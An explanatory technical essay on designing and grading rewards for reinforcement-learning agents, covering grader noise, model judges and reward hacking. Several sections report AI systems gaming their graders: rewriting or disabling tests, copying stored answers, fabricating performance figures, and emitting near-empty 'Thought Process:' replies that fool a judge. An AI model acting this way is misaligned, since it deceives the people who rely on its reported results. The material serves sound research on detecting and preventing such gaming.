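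Requiring a lookup before any change to the records, as Microsoft recommends, would catch the lucky rollout that refunds $40 without reading the rules. But an agent can call the lookup tool and ignore the reply, or look up the wrong order. Microsoft lists tool calls that pass a pattern check despite having the wrong content as a sign of reward hacking. The shop can make the requirement stricter by checking that the lookup names the right order and that the refund matches the amount the lookup returned. However, a strict requirement also rejects an agent that finds a good route the developer didn't foresee.

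The tools must also make the right steps possible. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that has a tool for escalating problems to a colleague but none for checking whether the colleague is available. Such an agent can never learn when escalation is appropriate.

Penalties for extra calls are meant to make agents faster and cheaper. AWS warns that a penalty on turns teaches an agent to answer before it has the information it needs, while a reward for tool calls teaches it to make as many as it can. Even a tiny penalty can matter under GRPO. Suppose the shop subtracts 0.01 per call, all eight refunds are right, and one rollout uses four calls while the others use five. The shorter rollout gets an advantage of 2.65. That is fine if the missing call was unnecessary, but if it was the call that reads the rules, the policy learns to skip it. When all eight rollouts fail, the same penalty favours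 the one that stopped after the fewest calls.

Applying the penalty only to correct rollouts solves the problem with failures, but not the problem with skipped rules. A cap on turns limits length without rewarding brevity. AWS suggests a cap of 1.5 times the number of turns a human walkthrough takes. The cap can cut off a rollout that needed a few more turns, so AWS recommends tracking unfinished rollouts separately from wrong answers.

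### An e-mail agent with extra rewards

OpenPipe trained the agent ART-E to answer questions, such as when a colleague plans to move to Portland, by searching an e-mail inbox and reading messages. It changes nothing, so its answer is its whole result and there is no final state to grade.

In the talk *How to Train Your Agent*, Kyle Corbitt of OpenPipe (2025) described how OpenPipe built the reward using e-mails from Enron, an energy company whose messages became public during its fraud case. OpenPipe gave Gemini 2.5 Pro batches of 20 e-mails and had it write questions with answers. A few thousand questions remained after OpenPipe filtered out the unrealistic ones. During training, a model grader compared the agent's answer with the reference answer.

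OpenPipe also added about eight smaller reward terms. One favoured fewer turns. The agent's average rose above six turns early in training, then fell below that of every prompted model OpenPipe tested. Another term gave wrong answers a much lower reward than "I don't know", and the trained agent made up fewer answers than the prompted models.

The size of that second penalty determines how cautious the agent becomes. If a right answer earns r, a wrong one w and "I don't know" earns d, answering has the higher average reward only when the chance of being right exceeds

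(d − w) / (r − w)

With rewards of 1, −1 and 0, the agent should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer costs 3 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 75%. Too large a penalty therefore teaches an agent to decline questions that it could usually answer. (These numbers are illustrative; Corbitt didn't give OpenPipe's.)

The trained model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, answered 96% of questions correctly, compared with 90% for o3, the best prompted model. The training run cost about $80 in computing and took an experienced engineer about a week. A company that sells training tools reported the result, and another language model generated the reference answers. Still, the result shows that grading the final answer can be enough when the question has a known answer and the agent can't change anything.

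OpenPipe found rewards for intermediate steps unnecessary, according to ZenML's summary of its write-up. They did not speed up training, probably because the model already found enough right answers to learn from. The credit problem is less serious when success is common. In an early experiment, OpenPipe gave partial credit for taking more turns, to encourage exploration, but the policy learned to repeat its last tool call until it reached the turn limit.

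Corbitt's other examples of reward hacking come from different OpenPipe projects. A policy training on a word puzzle got a perfect score by putting every word in every group, because the grader didn't check the groups' sizes. Another policy wrote headlines for a news site and was rewarded by a model that predicted their popularity. After about 1,200 training steps, it gave every article the same headline about mass layoffs at Google. OpenPipe fixed this by adding a model grader that checked whether the article supported the headline. In both cases, people found the problem by reading rollouts after a sudden jump in reward.

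### When an agent can change what the grader reads

An agent with tools can sometimes alter its grader, whereas a policy that only writes answers can at most exploit the grader's flaws. A coding agent that can edit every file in a project can edit the tests that determine its reward. If the refund grader reads the order's status and the agent has a tool for updating that status, the agent can mark the order as refunded without paying anyone. The shop should instead check the payment ledger, provided that only the payment system can write to it. Grading the final state is only safer than grading the message if the policy can't write directly to the part of the state that the grader reads.

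*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an arithmetic game. The policy must combine given numbers to reach a target and return two files, one with the problem and its solution and one with the test. It can solve the problem or tamper with the files. The training reward depended mainly on whether the returned test passed. The researchers also checked each solution against the original problem, but kept this true score out of training.

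Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to tamper and the other six got better at the game. The researchers then took the models that had not learned to tamper, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 demonstrations by o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They had kept only demonstrations that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these had passed by tampering. After this training, two Qwen models tampered in 80% to 90% of rollouts at their peak. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly tampered at all.

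The demonstrations also affected how the models tampered. One of the two Qwen models disabled the test, while a model trained with reinforcement learning alone changed the problem to suit an answer it could compute. A developer who filters demonstrations with the same test that supplies the reward can therefore unknowingly train a model to tamper. Filtering with the true score would have removed the demonstrations that contained tampering.

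Demonstrations can also help. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same game and added a second reward, learned from demonstrations, for similar behaviour. Although 10% of the demonstrations contained reward hacking, the policy hacked very little and solved almost as many problems as one trained on the true score. According to the paper, this depends on demonstrations that mostly contain good behaviour.

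In a harsher test, *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) trained two small models on medium and hard programming problems. The models could rewrite the function that tested their code, though they were not instructed to. They tried this in many rollouts from the first training step, but most attempts failed because the rewritten tests still contained checks that their own code could not pass. After about ten steps, they mostly returned to trying to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with versions that checked nothing. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

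By the end of training, Phi-4-mini, with about 4 billion parameters, had learned to tamper with the tests instead of learning to program. It cheated on 99.9% of test problems when it could. Without access to the tests, it solved only 1.2%, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without access.

The models seem to have gone back to cheating because they rarely earned reward by solving problems honestly. When Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini on easier problems, it kept solving them honestly. Llama 3.2 3B, which solved fewer of them, still went back to cheating. When the researchers limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, both models went back to cheating sooner.

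Wu and Tang describe the set-up as a stress test and note that removing an agent's permission to edit the tests is usually simpler than their own remedy. Both experiments used small models and short tasks. They show that a policy can learn to tamper without being instructed to, but they give little evidence of how often tampering occurs in a well-configured training run.

### How often finished agents take shortcuts

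In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 finished models from 2024 and 2025 on longer tasks, such as analysing logs, building data pipelines and speeding up programs. Each model could run commands and edit files. Thaman kept some grading files where the agent could reach them, as is common practice, but added no deliberate loopholes. Thaman scored separately whether the work was correct and whether the agent had used an exploit, such as changing a measurement or faking an intermediate result.

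The exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model, had a rate of 0.6%. This gap is consistent with reinforcement learning increasing exploitation, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect because the two models differ in all of their later training. On harder versions of the tasks, with the same loopholes, the rate rose for every model, reaching 22.3% for R1-Zero. Together with Wu and Tang's results, this suggests that models exploit loopholes more often when the intended solution is harder.

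Rates also jumped when Thaman combined five steps into one task. The fifth step was the first that the agent could not check itself, because the grader used hidden data.

Two of the rollouts show why it matters what a grader checks. In one, o3 found answers that the grader had stored in advance and copied them into its output. A grader that checked only the result would have given it full marks, because the output was correct. The shortcut was visible only in the log of its steps. In the other, R1-Zero submitted invented performance figures and an empty file in place of a trained model. The task's own checker passed the submission because it contained the expected files and fields. Recomputing the results on hidden data exposed the fabrication.

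Thaman protected the grader by moving grading files out of reach, blocking changes to protected files, making the format checks stricter and verifying intermediate steps. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Since Thaman did not train any models, the result does not show whether a policy would find new loopholes during thousands of further attempts.

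### Graders that look for evidence themselves

Checking the state is hard when the developer has no database to query, as with an agent that operates other companies' phone apps. Programmers can write a separate check for each task, but this is a lot of work. A model grader can read screenshots instead, but they may not show the relevant fact. For example, if the task is to take two photos, the camera screen doesn't show how many the agent saved.

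*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a grader that collects its own evidence. After the rollout, a language model specifies what would prove success, such as two new photos in the gallery. A second agent opens the gallery to check for them. The language model then compares the findings with the record of the rollout and accepts or rejects the rollout.

Dai and colleagues compared this with four earlier model graders, which used either the last screen or the whole rollout. The correct verdicts came from the benchmarks' hand-written checks. The table gives the graders' average accuracy on rollouts by three phone agents.

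| Grader | Last screen only | Whole rollout |
|---|---|---|
| DistRL | 75.3% | 86.1% |
| DigiRL | 78.5% | 84.6% |
| WebRL | 85.8% | 86.9% |
| StepCritic | 86.6% | 88.4% |
| ProRe | – | 93.7%, with its own evidence |

(The paper prints 85.3% for DistRL with the last screen, but the three figures behind that average give 75.3%.)

Seeing the steps improved every grader, and gathering new evidence improved accuracy further. Accuracy understates the difference for weak policies. One of the three agents succeeded on only 7.9% of tasks, so a grader that rejected everything would have been right 92.1% of the time. The earlier graders were 84% to 94% accurate on this agent's rollouts but judged its few successes poorly. When a grader rejects a rare success, it wastes the rollout GRPO would learn most from.

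ProRe works because checking a task is usually easier than doing it. The agent that collected the evidence completed about two-thirds of its checking tasks, compared with 28% to 54% of the original tasks. But the evidence has to be relevant. When Dai and colleagues used a simple fixed instruction to decide what to check, wrong acceptances fell from 7.7% to 2.6% of verdicts, but wrong rejections rose from 3.4% to 7.9%. Planning the checks for each task and organising the findings brought both to 3.4%.

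ProRe costs about $0.06 per rollout. At that rate, grading the 1,024 rollouts that AWS gives as an example of one training step would cost about $61. Dai and colleagues used ProRe to decide when an agent should retry a task, not to train a policy. This raised one agent's success rate by 22.4%, only 4.3% more than the gain with other graders.

### Agents that supply their own evidence

In *SmartSnap* (2025), a team at Tencent made the agent responsible for proving its success. The agent submits the numbers of selected steps, and the system shows a model grader the exact action and response from each. The agent can also take extra steps to produce better evidence, such as opening the list of transactions after adding one. A written summary would be poor evidence because the agent can gain reward by leaving out its failures, and the last screen may be uninformative if the agent has already returned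 to the home page.

The reward has four parts:

R = R_format + R_validity + R_complete + R_concise

The first part of the reward penalises formatting errors. The second gives a small reward, such as 0.5, for relevant evidence, even if that evidence shows that the task failed. The third gives 1 if the evidence proves success and 0 if it doesn't. The fourth subtracts a small amount for each piece of evidence. The grader must assume that anything the evidence doesn't show didn't happen.

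The team trained models on phone tasks from AndroidLab, a benchmark with 138 tasks in nine apps. Success rates rose by up to 26.08% for models with 8 billion parameters and up to 16.66% for those with 30 billion. These gains are over the same models with prompting alone, so they combine the effects of training and of asking for evidence.

The policy cannot fake a step, but it chooses which steps the grader sees. A refund agent could submit the step in which it refunded $40 and leave out a second refund it made by mistake. Requiring proof of success doesn't prevent this, because each piece of evidence is genuine. The shop would need an independent check of the ledger, or a required final step that lists every refund on the order. The reward for relevant evidence also lets an agent get some reward for opening the right screen and stopping.

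### The comparison that nobody has run

ProRe's experiment compares grading methods on the same rollouts, but it measures their accuracy before any policy has trained against them. It also treats the state checks' verdicts as correct, so it can't show where those checks are wrong. ART-E, Countdown-Code and SmartSnap do train policies, but each uses a different task.

To compare the methods directly, researchers could train copies of one agent on the same refund tasks, with the same number of rollouts and several runs per method. The reward would come from the final message in the first method, the tool calls in the second, the records in the third, and a formula that requires both correct records and the necessary lookups in the fourth. The tasks should include refunds that the rules forbid, payments that fail, and orders with more than one valid route to the right result. The researchers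 should repeat the test with an agent that can write to some of the records the grader reads.

People who don't know which copy produced a rollout would then examine the message, calls and records together on new tasks. Their verdicts would also show how many wrong acceptances and rejections each grader made at the start and end of training. If the copy trained on messages did as well as the one trained on records, most developers could avoid running an endpoint. If the copy trained on records made correct refunds but stopped reading the rules, developers would have to grade the steps as well.

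## How much inconsistent grading harms training

The shop's grader may score the same refund differently from one call to the next, whether it examines the message, the tool calls or the records. Two papers seem to disagree about how much this matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversed the rewards in a fifth of all groups, and the policy's score fell by less than one point. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that wrong answer keys lowered accuracy by 8% to 10%.

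Both results can be right because they come from testing different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a task came up, and such errors largely cancel over many updates. Zhu and Kang used the model's own wrong answers as the answer key, so training repeatedly rewarded the same mistakes.

### How often a model grader changes its verdict

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models each grade the same material three times with identical prompts and settings. In one task, MT-Bench, the grader reads two chatbots' conversations with a user and picks the better one or calls a tie. Qwen3-32B, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

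They also measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. Qwen3 scored 0.56 on MT-Bench but 0.79 when it only had to label a summary as consistent or inconsistent with an article. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.27 and 0.33 on the same two tasks.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a grader choose the most probable word at each step, but the output of hosted models still varies. One cause is that servers process requests in batches of changing size, which alters the rounding in the calculations and can change which word is chosen when two are almost equally probable.

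In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured this variation using a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero as the grader. It compared two models' answers to 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark three times on the same day. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) changed on an average of 21.2% of prompts between two runs. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the overall score.

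GRPO uses the individual scores, whereas a leaderboard needs only the total, so the 21.2% is more relevant to training. Most of the changes were close calls. The result changed for 43.4% of the prompts that a separate run had scored as ties, compared with about 5% of those with the clearest winners. Swapping two nearly equal rollouts does little harm, since either is reasonable to reinforce.

A more consistent grader isn't necessarily more useful. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a second run. But ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts, and more ties give GRPO fewer differences to learn from.

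Researchers also repeat calls to newer graders. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra to grade agents' research papers, along with their code and logs, and averaged four gradings of each rubric item. Its strict grade requires every item to pass, which magnifies small inconsistencies. If a rubric has 20 items and each verdict has an independent 2% chance of changing, a second grading will change at least one of them 33% of the time.

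### Changes in the service around the grader

Some inconsistency comes from changing the grader during a project. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the original instructions, compared with about 20% when the instructions stayed the same. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38.3% of outcomes. Neither change moved the average score by more than half a point, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed both.

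A provider can also replace or retire the grader model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000 and compared five older models with their successors. Each successor was measurably stricter or more lenient than its predecessor, by up to 133 points. One of the 12 models became unavailable partway through the study.

A constant shift in scores cancels out if one version of the grader scores the whole group. But if the provider changes versions halfway through a group of eight equally good replies, the four that the stricter version grades get an advantage of −1 and the other four get +1, however small the shift. Sunkavalli recommends scoring a fixed set of essays at regular intervals, and found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts.

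Timeouts cause grading errors if the developer's code scores a failed request as 0. The code that Plesner and colleagues used with their model graders did this. If 5% of requests fail at random, good and bad rollouts both lose 5% of their average reward, which hardly matters. Timeouts that mostly hit long rollouts are worse because they favour short ones.

Shared state can have a similar effect. If two rollouts use the same copy of the shop's database, the first one refunds the kettle, and the payment system rejects the second refund as a duplicate. The grader then rewards whichever rollout finished first.

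### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a grader accepts a share *a* of bad rollouts and rejects a share *b* of good ones, whatever the rollouts contain. A good rollout then earns 1 − b on average, and a bad one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that flips a coin has a J of 0. If J is negative, bad rollouts earn more reward than good ones. The model grader that gave correct MATH-500 answers 0.50 more reward than wrong ones had a J of 0.50.

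GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) showed that the average advantage of good rollouts then exceeds that of bad ones by J / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards the grader actually gives. The table applies this formula to a task on which one rollout in eight is good.

| Grader | a | b | J | Share accepted | Gap in average advantage |
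|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12.5% | 3.02 |
| Only false negatives | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10% | 2.67 |
| Only false positives | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 30% | 1.75 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 27.5% | 1.34 |

The second and third graders have the same J, but the false positives do more damage. Bad rollouts are so common on this task that a grader with false positives accepts many of them, which raises σ. On an easy task where seven rollouts in eight are good, the two results would swap.

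Rad and colleagues then modelled how the share of bad rollouts, p, changes during training:

dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p² (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls towards 0. If J is 0, p stays constant, and if J is negative, p rises towards 1. In this model, errors that leave J above 0 change how fast the policy learns but not the value p approaches, as long as the policy sometimes succeeds at the start.

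But training with an inconsistent grader may take far longer to reach the same end point. The share of bad rollouts eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the training time if the grader is perfect, but only in inverse proportion to the training time if it gives any false negatives. Cutting the remaining failures to a tenth then requires multiplying the training time by ten, instead of by about three.

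The result also assumes that grading errors are unrelated to the rollout's content. A grader can have a J of 0.9 across all tasks and still reward bad rollouts more than good ones on some of them. The result also assumes that no penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Gupta and Joshi note that with a KL penalty, the policy settles at a level that depends on J, so more training may never close the gap.

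### When the grader reverses a whole group

Plesner and colleagues analysed a different kind of error, in which the grader reverses every reward in a group at once. Each 1 becomes 0 and each 0 becomes 1, so every advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

where A is the advantage without errors. With p = 0.2, the factor is 0.6. For example, a lone success among eight refund rollouts normally gets 2.65. It now gets 2.65 four times out of five and −2.65 otherwise, which averages 1.59. The failures average −0.23 instead of −0.38. The expected update still points in the right direction, and does so for any p below 0.5.

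The same error rates can produce a different signal. Suppose that, for each group, the grader turns all good scores bad with probability 0.2 and, independently, turns all bad scores good with probability 0.2. The group's advantages are then correct 64% of the time, reversed 4% of the time and zero the other 32%. Their average is still 0.6 of the clean value, but the updates vary less.

The formula holds only if the grader's errors are independent each time it grades and each error reverses every reward in the group. With clipping, the average update may also no longer follow from the average advantage. Few real graders reverse whole groups, so the formula is more useful for explaining the experiment than for predicting what a particular grader will do.

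Random errors on single rollouts are more realistic than reversals of a whole group's scores, and they affect some groups that those reversals don't. If all eight refunds are right, reversing every score leaves the scores equal, and the policy learns nothing from the group. But if each score has its own 10% chance of being wrong, the scores will differ 57% of the time. The resulting advantages average zero over many groups, but within each group they still push the policy in an arbitrary direction.

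### Training runs with random errors

In four studies, researchers added random errors to otherwise reliable code graders. Plesner and colleagues trained policies on short Python tasks, as did Rad and colleagues. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems and PPO instead of GRPO. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) trained a small model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two runs per setting. All four studies measured the results with a grader that had no added errors. The figures for the Lv and Rad studies come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

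| Study | Policy | Errors added | Score with errors | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 20% of groups reversed | 0.896 | 0.900 |
| | | 30% of groups reversed | 0.880 | 0.900 |
| | | 40% of groups reversed | 0.817 | 0.900 |
| | | 10% of single rollouts reversed | 0.864 | 0.900 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 40% of questions reversed | 72.0% | 75.9% |
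| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | J = 0.3, mostly false negatives | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| | | J = 0.3, mostly false positives | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| Hou | OLMo 2 1B | 10% of verdicts reversed | 42.1% and 45.9% | 44.4% |

Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the scores of 10% of single rollouts hurt performance more than reversing those of 30% of groups, although the single-rollout result comes from only two runs. The percentage of wrong scores is therefore a poor guide to the harm unless one also knows how the errors are spread. The losses from group reversals are also uncertain. With 20% of groups reversed, the 95% confidence interval for the late-training difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and all the test results come from the same 90 problems.

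In Rad and colleagues' experiments, false positives also harmed training more than false negatives at the same J. The J / σ formula predicts this difference when the policy fails most of its tasks, as it did here.

Part of the signal is still lost after GRPO's normalisation, because the grader still gives 0s and 1s, and their standard deviation does not shrink along with J. Hou argues instead that normalisation cancels the loss exactly, because it removes any rescaling of the rewards. Hou also points to Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each step to the recent size of the updates, which could make up some of the difference. At a 30% error rate, Hou's two runs kept 61% and 83% of the normal improvement.

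The same grading errors do much more harm when the grader is used to choose among finished answers than when it is used in training. Hou measured an accuracy of 77.2% when a perfect grader picked the best of 32 answers, compared with 20.9% for a single answer. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the accuracy of best-of-32 selection fell to 53.1%. A single false positive can be selected as the final answer, whereas training spreads the errors over thousands of rollouts.

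Hou also tried a perfectly consistent grader that checked only the answer's format. Training with it produced 30% and 16% of the normal improvement, compared with 91% and 106% for the grader with 10% random errors. In these runs, what the grader measured mattered much more than how consistent it was.

Random errors caused much larger losses in other experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues' models lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty and without the clipping that GRPO normally uses. Restoring the clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so its absence caused part of the loss. In Hou's experiments, training on old rollouts without clipping lowered scores by 3.5 to 6.3 points,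 even with correct rewards.

Cai and colleagues found that errors can damage abilities that the training doesn't target. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama 3.2 3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them by replacing each reward r with (r − a) / J, which restores an average of 1 for good rollouts and 0 for bad ones. The corrected rewards vary more as J gets smaller, and the developer has to apply the correction after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise undo it. With real graders, Cai and colleagues' corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points, and El Mansouri and colleagues' correction gained up to 6.7.

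Some models improve even when the reward carries no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model had probably already seen the test problems. It could complete 54.6% of them when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8%. Lv and colleagues' result comes from a related Qwen model on the same benchmark, so it may overstate how much noise other models can tolerate.

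### Errors that stay in the answer key

Suppose the shop's data row gives the amount due for the kettle as $60, although the customer paid $40. The grader rejects every correct refund, so b is 1 on this task. It accepts the bad rollouts that refund $60, which make up a share a of all bad rollouts, so J = 1 − a − 1 = −a. Every time the task comes up, training pushes the policy towards the wrong amount, even if the grader is accurate on all the other tasks and never changes a verdict.

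Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys contained errors of this kind. Gupta and Joshi report that scores on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. In the latter case, the policy did no better than one rewarded only for format.

The harm did not show up in the reward, which was 149% higher on the noisy data because the wrong answers matched mistakes the policy already tended to make. Training on correct answers increased the range of problems the model could solve in several attempts, while training on wrong answers reduced it.

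Some earlier claims that models can learn from entirely wrong answers seem to come from faulty data. Zhu and Kang collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong and found that 16.4% were right, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form. Training on such answers as noise therefore includes some correct data. Rechecking the answers was the only remedy that worked in their tests. Corrections based on J failed even when they used the true error rates, because the errors depended on the question.

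Persistent errors don't always reduce accuracy much, as Zhang found with weak tests. Even when Zhang doubled the run's length, the share of wrong programs that earned reward did not grow, which fits Rad and colleagues' prediction for a positive J. But nearly half of the reward that the weak tests gave wrongly went to programs with real bugs. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous, because the policy can make them more common.

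### Errors that rollouts share

Rollouts of the same task often write their answers in the same form, so a checker that misreads one may misread them all. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) tested this on 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B to mathematics problems. The correlation between the checker's errors in the same group was 0.53. It was near zero for answers with units and between 0.47 and 0.69 for fractions, square roots and intervals.

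A standard formula from survey statistics converts a correlation ρ among n items into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 8 and ρ = 0.53, the result is 1.7, so a group of eight averages out grading errors less well than two independent rollouts would. A partial run with a 7-billion-parameter model gave a correlation of 0.66, which suggests that the problem could grow as policies improve. Xin notes that some of the correlation may arise only because all eight rollouts are attempts at the same easy or hard problem.

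In a single update, an error shared by all the answers can do less harm than separate errors. If a checker rejects all eight correct answers because they contain a fraction, the scores are equal and the policy loses a chance to learn. If it rejects four of them at random, the update pushes the policy away from those four correct answers. But the shared error recurs whenever a correct answer contains a fraction, so extra rollouts and longer training don't remove it.

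### Averaging calls and asking several graders

One remedy for an inconsistent grader is to call it several times and average the scores. If the errors are independent, averaging k calls divides their variance by k. When Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models judge whether summaries were consistent with their articles, taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run. Turning off random sampling made the verdicts more repeatable but slightly less accurate than those of an average single run with sampling.

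Averaging a grader's scores over several calls reduces random error but not bias, so it can make the policy learn the bias more efficiently. Suppose two replies are equally good, but the grader adds 0.05 to any reply that opens with an apology, and each call has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The apologetic reply scores higher 64% of the time with one call per reply. Averaging 16 calls per reply costs 16 times as much and raises this to 92%, so the policy learns to apologise more reliably.

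Sunkavalli found this pattern in essay grading. One or two calls to the grader gave scores that were repeatable by the study's standard, but further calls did not make them as accurate as a second trained person's. Sunkavalli concludes that repetition "sharpens a biased number". Calibrating the grader against human scores on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that calibration can fix, because it showed how strict the grader was, but it did not fix the grader's disagreements with people about individual essays.

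Using several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the votes of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to nine independent graders.

A panel can also agree because its members share an interpretation. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had 26 models and three trained examiners grade 15 answers to a mock Thai bar examination. The official rules don't cover how to mark a correct conclusion that omits the decisive section of the law. On the answers where this mattered, two examiners gave 6 to 8 points out of 10 and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the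 higher range, and none reproduced the stricter reading. There were only five such answers, but they show how agreement in a large panel can hide a gap in the rubric. Adding more models would not settle which reading to reward, so a person has to decide and put the rule in the rubric.

### What could change on long agent tasks

For short tasks, the evidence favours spending money on finding systematic grading errors before paying to call the grader several times on each rollout. Wrong answer keys, timeouts that mostly hit long rollouts, and biases towards certain phrases push the policy in the same direction each time. Random errors on single rollouts mainly slow training, although a fixed budget or a KL penalty can make the lost progress permanent.

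Long agent tasks may tolerate less random grading error, because success is often rare. Suppose an agent completes 1% of its rollouts correctly and the grader makes 5% errors in each direction. The grader then accepts about five bad rollouts for every good one, even though J is 0.9. By Rad and colleagues' formula, the gap in average advantage falls to 38% of its value with an error-free grader. Plesner and colleagues used much easier Python tasks, on which Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 before training.

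Real model graders also make several kinds of error at once. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a language model that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. The policy peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the grader's own scores kept rising. Each figure comes from one run, and the experiment can't separate random errors from those the policy learned to trigger.

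A training study of agents, which the literature still lacks, could start with refund tasks of twenty or more steps and a check of the final records that people have verified. Researchers would train copies of the same agent, adding a different error to each copy's reward:

- new random errors on single rollouts
- errors that always affect the same tasks
- errors that become more likely as rollouts get longer

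The overall rates of false positives and false negatives should be the same for every copy. Two more copies would learn from a real model grader, one scored by a single grader call per rollout and the other by the average of four calls. The researchers would need several runs of each, more than one model family, and tasks with both high and low initial success rates.

They should use the verified check to measure the agents at the usual training budget and again after several times as many steps. If the copies with random errors catch up by then, the errors only slowed their training. Comparing the two copies with a real grader would show whether four calls are worth the money or the shop should pay people to check its answer keys instead.

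## How models learn to exploit a grader, and whether a better grader prevents it

A grading error that the policy can trigger may, unlike a random one, spread until it supplies nearly all of the reward. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found such a case by accident in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. The grader, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer and replied YES or NO. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of the trained policy's responses contained only the words "Thought Process:". The grader marked about 90% of the policy's responses correct.

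A policy can learn to exploit a flaw in the grader only if it produces the behaviour that triggers the flaw and the grader rewards it. Many worked solutions open with words like "Thought process:", so a response that stopped there was probably easy for the policy to produce by chance.

Zhao and colleagues then gave several graders ten near-empty answers, including a single space, a colon and the word "Solution". Averaged over five sets of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted these answers 80.6% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. The general-purpose graders were instructed to reject anything unclear or incomplete. These rates describe only the graders, so they can't show which flaw a policy will learn to exploit.

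### Triggers that help and triggers that harm

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built flaws into a grader. Their tasks were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They then made the program also accept any response containing a certain word.

| Grader | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
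| Correct checker | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Also accepts anything with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also accepts anything with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two words had such different effects because the policy used each in a different kind of answer. With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start and then did the sum, mostly correctly. Once nearly every response contained the word, nearly all of them earned full reward, and the policy had nothing more to learn from. With "python", the policy wrote a short program and invented its output, since it had no way to run the code. Training rewarded the invented answers, and the policy lost the ability to do the sums.

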